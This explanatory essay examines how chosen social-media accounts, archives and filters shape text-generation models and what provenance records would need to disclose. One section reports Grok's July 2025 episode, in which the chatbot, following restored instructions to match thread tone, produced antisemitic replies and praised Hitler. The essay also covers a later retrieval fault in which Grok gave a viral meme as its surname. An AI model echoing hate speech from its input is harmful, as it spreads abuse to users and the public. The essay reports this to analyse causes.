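# How the choice of social-media accounts and data dumps shapes text-generation models, and what provenance records would need to show

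## How social-media posts reach a text-generation model

A text-generation model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a large body of existing writing, which often includes social-media posts because they are plentiful and close to the way people talk. Developers may choose whose posts to include by picking accounts, or someone else may have made that choice when assembling an archive years earlier for another purpose. The choice can shape what the model writes, and it often leaves little trace that people outside the project could find.

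### The Twitter Turing Test

A browser game called the Twitter Turing Test is a small-scale example of how social-media posts reach a text-generation model. It launched on June 30, 2020, according to hunted.space's *Twitter Turing Test* (2020). Players read a tweet and guessed whether a person or a program had written it. They could pick from four categories: Republicans, Democrats, venture capital and COVID-19. The game's maker, Yoav Zimmerman, explained in his Product Hunt launch post, *Twitter Turing Test*, that the program was OpenAI's language model GPT-2, further trained on each category of tweets.

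Each category began as a plain text file of account names. The README in the code repository for Model Zoo's *Twitter Turing Test* describes the steps. A developer runs a script with the name of a category, such as "republicans", and the script passes the accounts in the matching file to a scraper, which collects tweets from the public website. Twitter kept blocking the scraper after a few minutes, so Zimmerman spread the work over five rented servers. Crude filters are then meant to remove replies and tweets with links, but Zimmerman admits that some get through. GPT-2 trained on the remaining tweets for one epoch (one pass over the data), or two for COVID-19, whose dataset was slightly smaller. Training each model took between 6 and 16 hours on a single graphics processor.

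The text file is a *user list*, a file of account names, or a rule that produces one, that determines whose posts enter a dataset. The *selection rule* is the criterion for including an account or a post. Zimmerman also put the four scraped collections online for anyone to reuse. A developer who downloads one of these collections never sees the user list. To that developer, the collection is a *data dump*, a bulk archive of posts from all or part of a platform, usually compiled by someone other than the model's developer.

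Zimmerman took the two party lists from a repository belonging to another developer, Max Woolf, who had written a script for downloading tweets. Woolf's README, which survives in Ecosyste.ms' *download-tweets-ai-text-gen*, explains how to give the script a text file of usernames but doesn't mention the party lists or how anyone compiled them. A player could therefore open the Republican file and read the names without learning how they were chosen. The names might suggest a selection rule, but they would be a poor guide to who was left off.

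Developers use lists of accounts partly to get enough text. In a guide to building parody bots, Woolf, writing as minimaxir, recommends at least one megabyte, which is tens of thousands of tweets. Few accounts have that many, so the README suggests combining several "similar" usernames. Even a developer who only wants enough text to train on must then decide whether "similar" refers to party, job, sense of humour or something else.

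Filtering also affects which posts reach a model. In W&B's *Hugging Tweets*, Boris Dayma describes building a tool that imitates a single account. Dayma started with the account's last 3,200 tweets, the most that Twitter's official interface would return, then removed retweets, links and short or "boring" tweets such as "Thank you", which left only 100 to 300 kilobytes. Dayma credits this curation with 85% of the quality of the results. That figure looks like a practitioner's rough estimate, since no measurement is shown, but it fits the effort Dayma describes. One can also infer, although neither Dayma nor Zimmerman tested this, that a filter that drops replies shrinks the share of the data from people who mostly reply, even though their names stay on the list of accounts.

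### Tokens and training stages

Before a language model can use a tweet, software splits the text into *tokens* (common words, fragments of words or punctuation marks) and gives each distinct token a number. On the model-hosting site Hugging Face, hjian42 reports that 4.7 million tweets make roughly 100 million tokens, or about 21 tokens per tweet.

The model is trained by *next-token prediction*. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that did follow. Suppose a post reads "Thank you for your service" and the model has reached "your". If it assigned "service" a probability of 0.05, the penalty is about 3.0; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions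 or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty. The penalty depends on which token came next in the posts supplied, regardless of whether the post is true or whether most people would have written the same thing. To write, the model predicts the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers usually train in stages, and posts can come in at any of them.

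*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across very large text collections. It produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-2 was a base model when Zimmerman and Woolf started working with it. Posts may enter pretraining as a platform's archive or as a small part of a general web collection. Companies also change their policies on using posts. In 2024 the technology news site Thurrott quoted a support page on which X (formerly Twitter) said it had not used X posts to pretrain Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. By then X was already using public posts for training and fine-tuning. X's current help page omits the denial and lists public posts, engagement figures and profiles among the data that X may share with xAI for training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025)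 has opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts for this purpose. Meanwhile, Vidonne (2025) noted in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune* that X's developer terms now forbid others from training or fine-tuning a "foundation or frontier model" on X content.

*Continued pretraining* is further next-token training of an existing model on a new collection. Dayma lists pretraining on a large Twitter dataset of many people as future work, which would be continued pretraining if it were done to GPT-2.

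*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and the Twitter Turing Test used its user lists at this stage. Fine-tuning on raw tweets involves the same arithmetic as pretraining, but the amount of text and the purpose differ. Tweets are short, and GPT-2 trains on a few paragraphs at a time, which Woolf puts at about five to ten tweets, so the model may learn that one person's tweet leads on to the next. Woolf's software therefore marks where each tweet starts and stops, and Dayma also shuffled the tweets between epochs. If there is too little text, the model may memorise tweets and repeat them word for word.

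*Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers, so that the model follows instructions. Posts are less suited to this because they rarely pair a request with a good answer. But X's help page also covers people's exchanges with Grok, many of which are public. For example, when someone tags the bot under a news story to ask about it, their post is also a request.

### Training and retrieval: Grok in July 2025

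Posts can also affect a model's output without any training, through *retrieval*, which places posts in the model's input when it answers. According to X, Grok can decide whether to search public posts and the web before it replies. The search results are added to its input, along with the user's question and the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions from the operator.

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI attributed this behavior to a cause other than the posts in Grok's training data, in an explanation that the web page *groks instructies* copies at length.

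At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed code that ran before its model, Grok, received input, and accidentally restored old instructions. xAI later ran ablations, which test the effect of removing one component at a time, and blamed three passages. One told Grok not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Under these instructions, Grok went along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, instead of refusing or answering responsibly. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on July 8 and deleted the instructions.

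According to this explanation, the offending posts were in Grok's input, directly above its reply, and Grok was instructed to match them. xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model".

xAI has an obvious interest in blaming a stray block of code rather than its main product. The claim that no other service running on a Grok model was affected, if accurate, supports xAI's explanation. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported that users could still talk to the chatbot in a private tab after xAI froze its public account. If the same model behaved acceptably with other instructions and no hostile thread in front of it, the input is the more likely cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, judged two days after the episode that Grok's training, including how xAI tells the model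 to respond, and the material it aggregates had both probably played a part. The two views are compatible, since perhaps a model trained on different text would have answered the same instructions more mildly. Training data could then help explain why Grok was capable of such replies, but it does not explain why they started on a Tuesday and stopped that afternoon.

A *provenance record* is a document that states where a dataset came from, how its makers selected it and what they did to it before training. Such a record would not have helped explain the episode. By xAI's account the model had not changed, so even a perfect record of its training data, listing every account, would have been the same on July 6 and July 8.

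A history of the instructions would have been the useful document. xAI did publish a history of sorts on its GitHub page (now named SpaceXAI), in a public repository of prompts for the chat assistant and the bot on X. But the programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about political correctness never appeared in the repository's history.

A smaller fault a few days later involved retrieval alone. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on July 15, xAI said that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so it searched the internet when people asked for one. It found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. xAI adjusted the prompts to fix the problem.

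The meme also shows how material a model retrieves from a thread could later become training data for its successor. Grok's replies on X are themselves public posts, and X's terms allow it to pass public posts and Grok's results to xAI for training. xAI has not said that this happened with these posts.

### What changes when the list changes

Setting retrieval aside, how does a model's output change if only the list of accounts used in training changes? Could an outsider have predicted that change?

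Keeping all else equal means using the same base model, amount of text, number of epochs, filters, and settings for generating text. The Twitter Turing Test falls slightly short of this because its COVID-19 model was trained for two epochs and the others for one. A student project, *SomethingPolitical GPT2*, came closer. The students collected posts with more than five comments from two Reddit communities, r/Democrats and r/Republican. They trained three copies of the smallest GPT-2, one on each community and one on equal parts of both, with one megabyte of text apiece. They also fixed the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. With this design, a consistent difference between the models' outputs has few likely causes other than the posts. Such a difference is a *skew*, a measurable gap between a model's output and that of a stated comparison, caused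 by whose posts were used in training. The mixed model is a useful comparison because it makes it possible to tell which of the two partisan models moved further.

The same training settings may work better for some lists of accounts than for others. Dayma tried many combinations of settings on different Twitter accounts and found that the best combination depended on the account. One person's tweets were also consistently much harder for the model to predict than anyone else's. If two models were trained on different lists with the same settings, some of the difference between them could therefore reflect how predictable the people's tweets are, regardless of their opinions.

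In a guide to parody bots, Woolf suggests that a bot's public profile name the account or accounts behind its training data, which many larger projects do not do. For a bot that imitates one comedian, this is nearly full disclosure. For a bot trained on a party list, it would produce a long list of names without the rule used to select them. X's help page for Grok gives neither the accounts nor the selection rule. It covers the kinds of data X may share and how to opt out, but not whose posts xAI used or how much weight each account carried.

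## Which social-media collections have trained text generators

The Twitter Turing Test had public lists of accounts, but much of the social-media text used to train language models comes from larger collections without such lists: samples of a platform's traffic, archives of whole forums, or a company's own store of posts. How a collector obtains these posts still affects whose posts are included.

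### Samples of Twitter's live stream

For years Twitter offered outsiders a live feed of public tweets. Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves online material, put years of this feed on the Internet Archive for anyone to download. For *BERTweet*, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) started with 4 terabytes of it, covering January 2012 to August 2019. They kept English tweets of 10 to 64 words, dropped retweets, and replaced links and mentions of other users with placeholders. That left 845 million tweets, to which they added 5 million about COVID-19 from early 2020, for a total of 850 million.

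BERTweet is a *masked language model*, trained to predict hidden words in a tweet from the words on both sides. It is good at labelling text but does not write tweets, and the team tested it on tasks such as tagging parts of speech and detecting irony. BERTweet and its relatives are useful examples here mainly because their makers described their sampling in far more detail than most developers of commercial text generators do.

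*TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) describes another family of masked models, trained mostly on tweets collected through Twitter's Academic API, which let researchers search old tweets. The team searched for English tweets containing very common words, at five-minute intervals around the clock. Their first model used 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, including some from the Internet Archive. They then added 4.2 million each quarter, reaching 124 million by the end of 2021. A follow-up, *Tweet Insights* (2023), describes a collection of 220 million tweets from 2018 to 2022.

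Loureiro and colleagues assumed that bots are among the most active users, so they deleted every tweet from the busiest 1% of accounts. Such a rule can remove much of the text. In *Just Another Day on Twitter*, Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023) collected all 375 million tweets from one day in September 2022 and found that 0.44% of the accounts that posted wrote half of the tweets, and 1.7% wrote three-quarters. The 1% rule would have removed between half and three-quarters of that day's tweets. It probably removed a smaller share of the TimeLMs data, because the team had already excluded retweets and its sample would have caught only a few tweets from most heavy posters. It was still a large decision about whose words to keep. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, left heavy posters in.

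A random sample of tweets overrepresents accounts that post often. On the day that Pfeffer and colleagues studied, the accounts that wrote half of the tweets each posted at least 39 times, while most active accounts posted once or twice. The bot-detection software they ran flagged nearly 20% of active accounts as likely automated. Twitter was also not transparent about how it drew the samples it provided, so even a collector who saved everything in a sample feed could not be sure what was missing.

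Later collections were bigger. *TurkishBERTweet* (2023) describes a masked model trained on 894 million Turkish tweets, which its makers collected from over ten years of the Twitter stream. They observe that a few accounts wrote a large share of the tweets. Pfeffer and colleagues also mention Bernice, trained on 2.5 billion tweets, and TwHIN-BERT, trained on 7 billion in more than 100 languages.

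### Reddit archives

Reddit consists of forums called *subreddits*, where people post submissions and comment on them. The Pushshift project has collected Reddit data since 2015. In *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*, Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) report that the archive holds 652 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments, posted in 2.9 million subreddits between June 2005 and April 2019. Each record includes the author's account name, the subreddit, the time and the score, so someone with enough storage could work out how much of the archive each account wrote.

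Other versions of the Pushshift data are narrower. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) describes one that covers the top 20,000 subreddits up to December 2022 and a newer one that covers 40,000. A developer who reports using "Pushshift" might therefore mean nearly all of Reddit or only its top subreddits.

In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft trained a text generator directly on 147 million Reddit exchanges from 2005 to 2017, about 1.8 billion words. They trained some versions from scratch and started others from GPT-2. Reddit discussions branch, and the team turned every path from the first post to a final reply into one training example, so a comment that drew 50 separate lines of reply could appear in 50 examples. The team did not measure the effect of this, but unless a later step removed the repeats,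 people whose comments drew many separate lines of reply would have had more influence on the model than people whose comments drew none.

Zhang and colleagues narrowed the data further by dropping exchanges that contained links and replies that matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases. They also dropped "a large number of subreddits" that seemed likely to contain offensive content, which excluded anyone who posted only there. In describing the dataset, they don't name those subreddits or say how many there were. They also removed bland replies made up almost entirely of very common phrases, much as Dayma dropped "boring" tweets when training single-account bots.

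Even after all this, the team withheld the text-generation code because the model was occasionally toxic. Other traces of the training data may be harmless. When someone asked for the boiling point of water, DialoGPT answered, "I think it's about 212 F." The Fahrenheit could just as easily come from Reddit's many American users as from the web pages that GPT-2 had already trained on.

In tests, people strongly preferred DialoGPT to PersonalityChat, an older Microsoft text generator trained on Twitter data and used commercially through the company's cloud service. The two systems had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't show whether DialoGPT's Reddit data was better for training than PersonalityChat's Twitter data.

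### Reddit votes and WebText

Reddit had already influenced GPT-2 before anyone turned the model into DialoGPT. For *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI wanted a large and varied collection of web pages, but they found that much of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, was of poor quality. Having people sort through it would have cost too much, so they collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 *karma* (upvotes minus downvotes). They took this score as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

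WebText began with 45 million links posted on Reddit up to December 2017. After the team removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, it contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. It includes the linked pages rather than the discussion around them, so the selection depended on Reddit's users, but journalists, bloggers and others wrote most of the text.

The team removed duplicates, so a page with 30,000 karma would go in once, the same as a page at the threshold of 3. Near the threshold, one or two votes could decide whether a page got in. Baumgartner and colleagues note that Reddit adds noise to displayed scores to confuse spam bots, so chance may also have played a part.

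The four models in the Twitter Turing Test all started from GPT-2, which was trained on pages that Reddit users had upvoted. A full account of the training data for the model that wrote "Republican" tweets would therefore need to include the Reddit vote filter as well as the list of Republicans.

Hugging Face warns people who download GPT-2 that its training data is not available to browse, but the vote rule is simple enough for others to copy. One replication, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"*, has 8,013,769 documents, very close to the original count. A successor, OpenWebText2, takes its links from Pushshift's archives and has 17.1 million documents linked in posts up to April 2020. Neither is an exact copy because, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI did not disclose the details of its "heuristic based cleaning", and because web pages change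 or disappear between scrapes.

### Forum conversations in Google's models

Google used social media on a much larger scale. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a family of conversational models with up to 137 billion parameters, and "dialogs data from public forums" made up half of their pretraining data. The whole dataset held 1.56 trillion words, including 1.12 billion dialogues with 13.4 billion utterances. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reports that social-media conversations also made up half of the 780 billion tokens used for PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters. That half, 390 billion tokens, is roughly 18 times the size of BERTweet's collection.

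Neither breakdown names a platform. LaMDA's 13.4 billion utterances are more than twice the 6.3 billion submissions and comments in Pushshift's archive of Reddit up to April 2019, so that archive, with each post counted once, could not account for them all. Google might have used other forums or later posts, or counted the same comment several times because it belonged to several conversations, as in DialoGPT's data.

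Google's developers chose this mix to make LaMDA better at dialogue, and left its effect on other tasks for future work. Before further training for safety, the model could produce replies that read like comments from the middle of a forum thread. When someone asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, it replied, "Why was it removed?" The developers picked such examples to illustrate what safety training changed, so the examples don't show how often such replies occurred.

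Researchers who have the training data can test how part of it affects a model. Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's training examples and found that only 0.34% contained a sentence along with its translation. They then trained small models without the detected translation pairs. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this lowered scores for translating widely used languages into English by 7.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The effect was smaller in a model with 8 billion parameters. They did not run a similar test on particular forums or accounts, and people outside Google could not run one without the data.

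### Lists of accounts and newer open collections

The source accounts are easiest to identify for small bots that imitate particular people. *TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 Twitter bots that imitated 17 people's accounts. Six copied Donald Trump, two copied Elon Musk and two copied the absurdist comedy account dril. One combined the accounts of Justin Trudeau and someone called Jaden. At least ten of the bots ran on GPT-2, and most of the others used older methods. The researchers searched for accounts that openly described their text as automatic, so the set would not include bots that hid their origins.

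Longer lists of accounts can be misleading about where the text came from. *TweetBERT* (2020) describes a masked model whose makers trained it on tweets from the 100 accounts with the most followers and from Twitter's top 100 hashtags. They chose the celebrity accounts because those were sure to be authentic, and the hashtags to capture how ordinary people write. The smaller version of the collection has 140 million tweets. If the team could get only 3,200 tweets per account, the limit that Dayma ran into, the 100 celebrities would supply 320,000, or about 0.2% of the total. Even their complete histories would probably be a small part of the collection. Nearly all the text would then come from people who used the hashtags, who aren't named in any list.

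Researchers have also begun to collect posts from Bluesky, a newer platform that resembles Twitter. One such dataset, BluePrint, is meant for models that imitate different kinds of user. Its makers group similar accounts into clusters, which hides individuals but also makes it harder to check who was included. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) draws on 59 of these clusters, 250 users of X, and 492 users of the Reddit community r/politics, whose comments came from Pushshift. The researchers chose X users with at least 20 replies in the test data, which favors people who argue a lot. They tested nine openly available models with several methods of imitation, including fine-tuning. Software could still pick out the machine-written replies 70–80% of the time, and fine-tuning sometimes made them easier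 to spot.

Other open collections include twitter100m, a set of tweets on Hugging Face, and archives of fringe platforms such as 4chan and Gab.

### Platforms' own posts

A platform's owner can train on users' posts without an archive or a scraper. In July 2024, according to MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024), X turned on a setting for all users, without telling them, that let it use their posts "for training and fine-tuning". That year X still denied having pretrained Grok on posts.

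xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* (2026), which EU rules require, lists "X social media posts" among the data used to pretrain Grok 4.5. The equivalent passage in *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from a month earlier, lists only "social media posts" and doesn't name the platform. Both versions put the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, but the passage doesn't break this down, so posts could be a small or large share of it.

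Meta describes its social-media training data in almost the same words for several models. The Llama 4 model card (a document describing the model), reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's interactions with Meta AI". In a July 2026 summary for its Muse Spark model, Meta (2026) again lists publicly shared posts from both platforms. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores developers on openness, accepted this level of detail in its *Meta Transparency Report* and awarded Meta the point for explaining how it acquires data.

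Meta's sentence does give one selection rule, that posts must be public. This excludes people who keep their accounts private, and they may well differ from people who don't. Opt-outs could add a regional difference. Weatherbed reported in *Meta fed its AI on almost everything you've posted publicly since 2007* (2024) that people outside the EU had no way to keep their public posts out of training. If many Europeans objected, Meta's data would contain fewer of their posts than their numbers on the platforms suggest, but we can't check this from Meta's sentence.

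The table compares the main collections. "Not named" and "not given" refer to the descriptions discussed above.

| Collection | Platform and period | Size | Selection already built in | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet corpus | Twitter, 2012–2020 | 850 million tweets | English, 10–64 words, no retweets | BERTweet (labels text) |
| TimeLMs corpus | Twitter, 2018–2021 | 124 million tweets | English, common words, busiest 1% of accounts removed | TimeLMs (label text) |
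| Pushshift archive | Reddit, 2005–2019 | 6.3 billion submissions and comments | Some versions cover only top subreddits | Open models tested on r/politics |
| DialoGPT dataset | Reddit, 2005–2017 | 147 million exchanges | Offensive subreddits and bland replies removed | DialoGPT |
| WebText | Pages linked from Reddit, to 2017 | 8 million documents | At least 3 karma, no Wikipedia | GPT-2 |
| LaMDA's dialogues | Public forums, not named | 13.4 billion utterances | Not given | LaMDA |
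| PaLM's conversations | Social media, not named | About 390 billion tokens | Not given | PaLM |
| Twitter Turing Test files | Twitter, to 2020 | Four account lists | Party, profession or topic | Four versions of GPT-2 |
| BluePrint | Bluesky | 59 clusters in one test | Similar accounts grouped together | Open models |
| X posts | X, period not given | Part of over 10 trillion tokens | Setting on by default | Grok 4.5 |
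| Facebook and Instagram posts | Both platforms, period not given | Not given | Public posts only | Llama 4 |

### Who can still use which posts

Outsiders could not build many of these collections today. In 2020 Baumgartner and colleagues described a "post-API age" in which Facebook and Twitter had restricted access after privacy scandals, but they still counted Reddit among the open platforms. In 2023 X (formerly Twitter), Reddit and TikTok all changed their terms for third-party access to data, according to *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic*. Twitter ended free access to its API that year, including the academic access that Loureiro's and Pfeffer's teams had used. Reddit began charging heavy users of its API and cut off Pushshift, then later restored its access only to serve Reddit's moderators.

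Reddit then sold access to companies that could afford it. In February 2024 it announced an agreement that allows Google to train models on its content, and OpenAI signed a similar partnership in May. In its filing to go public, Reddit valued the data-licensing contracts it had signed in January 2024 at $203 million over two to three years. Such a license gives a developer a supply of new posts and the right to use them, but it does not require the developer to disclose which subreddits it chose. The public announcements did not list any subreddits.

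Platforms have also tried to stop others from training on their content. X's developer terms ban using its content to train foundation models, but they most clearly bind people who signed up for the API and are harder to enforce against scrapers who never did. In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts whose copyright belongs to its users. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had trained on Reddit content without permission, which Anthropic disputed. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that it accused of harvesting Reddit posts from Google's search results.

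X's ban does not stop xAI, Grok's developer. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, so the posts and the model now belong to the same company. Meta was in that position from the start. By late 2026, platform owners and the companies that pay them have the most recent posts, while researchers without a license often rely on old copies. Pagan and colleagues, for example, were still using Pushshift in late 2025. The gap is growing between the posts outsiders can study and those in the newest commercial models. Researchers can use a 2022 archive to test how a selection rule works, but not to find out what xAI's rule did with posts from 2026.

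## How a list of accounts becomes a pattern in the output

A developer could mostly calculate in advance how a list of accounts will affect a model's output. Each account supplies some number of posts, filters remove some of them, and training fits the model to the rest. The output therefore depends on how much each person posts as well as on who is on the list.

### From accounts to a mixture of posts

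A collector often begins with a *seed list* of a few accounts or keywords that clearly belong, then expands it. For example, Yang, Hui and Menczer (2020), in *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations*, collected tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections by starting with a few well-known hashtags, such as #maga and #bluewave, and adding others that appeared in the same tweets. The final list of 143 hashtags brought in about 60 million tweets from 3.5 million accounts. A collector can expand a list of accounts similarly, for example by adding everyone the seed accounts retweet. Each round adds accounts linked to those already on the list, so a lopsided seed list can grow into a long list that is lopsided in the same way.

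The collector then downloads posts from every account. People post at very different rates, and unless the collector corrects for this, the collection is a mixture in which each account's weight is its share of the posts:

p_S(x) = Σ_u w_u p_u(x)

Here x is a possible post, and p_S(x) is the chance that a post picked at random from the collection S is x. For a single account u, p_u(x) is the same chance when picking only from that account's posts, and w_u is the account's share of the posts in S. Σ_u is the sum over all the accounts.

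The mix of views in a collection of posts can differ widely from the mix among the people who wrote them, because some people post far more than others. Suppose a list has 1,000 accounts. A hundred are heavy posters with 900 posts each, and 70% of their posts express view A. The other 900 are light posters with 10 posts each, and 40% of their posts express A. If every person counts equally, the average share of posts expressing A is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%. But the heavy posters wrote 90,000 of the 99,000 posts, or 91%, so A appears in 67% of the collection.

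The 24-point gap is the product of two numbers. One is the heavy posters' share of the posts minus their share of the people, which is 81 points. The other is the 30-point difference in views between heavy and light posters. If either were zero, counting posts would give the same answer as counting people.

### How training fits the mixture

Adding up the next-token penalties for all the tokens in a post gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole post. Training lowers the average of this total over the collection:

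average penalty = −Σ_x p_S(x) ln p_model(x)

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Between the collection and the model, it is:

KL(p_S ‖ p_model) = Σ_x p_S(x) ln [p_S(x) / p_model(x)]

Splitting the logarithm gives:

KL(p_S ‖ p_model) = Σ_x p_S(x) ln p_S(x) + average penalty

The first term on the right depends only on the posts, so training cannot change it, and anything that lowers the average penalty lowers the divergence by the same amount. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) sets out this equivalence in full. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. A model with the lowest possible penalty would therefore write posts in the same proportions as they appear in the collection.

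Suppose that, in the example, a single token reveals whether a post expresses A. A model that gives A's token a probability of 67% has an average penalty of about 0.63. The penalty would be 0.75 if the model instead gave it 43%, the share among people, and 0.83 if it gave it 90%. Training reduces the average penalty, so it pulls the model towards 67%.

The average penalty is a weighted average of the penalties on each account's posts, with the same weights w_u. Each heavy poster in the example counts 90 times as much as each light poster, and the calculation does not include the number of people who wrote the text. Social scientists face the same problem when they study opinion through posts. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) point out in *TED-On* that researchers cannot treat posts as independent traces from equal numbers of people.

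A model fitted to the collection must still give some probability to posts from accounts that rarely post, because giving any post zero probability would incur an infinite penalty. A long post adds more token penalties than a short one, so when a model cannot fit everything well, fitting the long posts usually lowers the total penalty more.

### How unequal posting is

In the invented example, 10% of the people write 91% of the posts. Real figures are similar. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter produced 80% of the group's tweets. Pew's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, which covers three months of 2021, reports that the top 25% produced 97%.

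In both studies, the busy group's share of the tweets is about 70 points higher than its share of the people. A collection of everyone's tweets would therefore shift by about seven-tenths of the difference in views between the busy group and the rest. The shift would be 21 points with the example's 30-point difference. With a 5-point difference it would be 3.5 points, and a developer might reasonably ignore a shift that small.

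Posting is uneven on other platforms too. According to *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025), 20% of users or fewer often write 60% of the comments in larger subreddits, while in smaller ones it might take 40% of users to reach that share. On Bluesky, *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024) reports that active users averaged about three posts a day, but most posted less often and some accounts posted several hundred times.

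Collecting data for longer probably would not reduce the imbalance much. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) tracked activity on X, Gab and YouTube and found that inequality stayed broadly stable within each platform. The likes and replies that posts received were more consistently lopsided than the number of posts people wrote.

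It is less clear how much heavy posters differ from everyone else. In its 2019 study, Pew Research Center found that they were much more likely to be women and to tweet regularly about politics, but many of their attitudes differed only modestly from those of people who tweeted rarely. So the 30-point difference in the example is probably too large for many subjects.

Yang and colleagues found a much bigger difference in the midterm tweets. They drew one sample of accounts at random and another with each account's chance of selection proportional to its number of tweets (w_u in the formula). The random sample was fairly balanced between left and right. The weighted sample had two peaks, with more accounts on the conservative side. Over 65% of its accounts had posted more than 100 political tweets, compared with at most 12% in the other groups, and over 70% had shared at least one link to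 a low-credibility site. Yang and colleagues studied accounts rather than language models, but a model trained on all 60 million tweets would learn from each account in proportion to its number of tweets, as in the weighted sample.

Both findings may be right. Pew surveyed American adults about many things, while the midterm data came from anyone who used political hashtags, including bots. Political discussion is also more concentrated than tweeting in general. In another Pew analysis, reported by Courthouse News, 6% of users wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics.

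When someone gives a model a political prompt, each account's weight is its share of the posts that resemble the prompt, rather than its share of the whole collection. Suppose, in the example, that all of the heavy posters' posts concern the subject but only one in ten of the light posters' posts do, with the same split of views. Among the posts on the subject, the share for A rises from 67% to 70%.

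### Tweets that never reach the collection

Even with a well-chosen list of accounts, the platform's access limits determine which posts can be collected. Twitter's free filtered stream returned tweets that matched chosen keywords, places or accounts, but only up to 1% of all tweets on the platform at the time. *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared this stream with the complete paid feed for tweets about Syria over 28 days from December 2011. On an average day, the free stream delivered 43.5% of the matching tweets, and coverage dropped when people tweeted more. Its ranking of the most popular hashtags was unreliable and sometimes negatively correlated with the ranking in the full feed, while random samples of the same size ranked them well.

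However, the stream covered roughly the same proportion of users as of tweets, which Morstatter and colleagues took as a sign that it did not favour very active users. A model trained on such a stream might therefore get too few tweets from a busy news day without getting too many from any one kind of account.

Twitter also offered a 1% sample of all tweets, with no keywords. *When is it Biased?* (2014) treated this sample as random and used it to look for bias in the filtered stream. But Twitter selected the tweets by time, and at least in 2016, the sample consisted of those that reached its servers during a fixed ten-millisecond window in each second. This is effectively random for someone typing on a phone, but an automated account that posts on a timer may hit the window almost every time or miss it every time, so its weight could be anything from zero to 100 times what a random sample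 would give it.

Elmas (2023) explains in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* that the Internet Archive files behind BERTweet came from this 1% sample. Their one great advantage is that Archive Team saved the tweets live and kept them even if they later disappeared from Twitter.

Elmas used the files to measure what a late collector would miss. Of 3.48 million tweets from 2020, only 61% were still available in October 2021. Across the datasets for which Twitter gave reasons, account suspensions caused 54% of the losses and deletions by users caused 34%. Losses varied widely by subject, with 70% of tweets about a new iPhone surviving but only 15% of those about the QAnon conspiracy theory.

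The remaining tweets also leaned further left. Elmas scored users' politics from the accounts they followed, on a scale from −5 to +5, with positive scores leaning Republican. The average in the 2020 sample fell from 0.15 to −0.23. The method produced scores for only 15% of the tweets, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the direction was the same in almost all the datasets. In a separate collection of tweets about immigration, 46% of those depicting immigrants as threats remained, compared with about 65% of those depicting them as heroes or victims.

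Earlier evidence was more reassuring. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) covers 30 datasets with 147 million tweets and reports that the surviving text was still largely representative of the original. Elmas suggests that some of those datasets were about uncontroversial events, such as the Super Bowl, and that Twitter may have moderated less then. The overall vocabulary could also survive while one political side shrinks.

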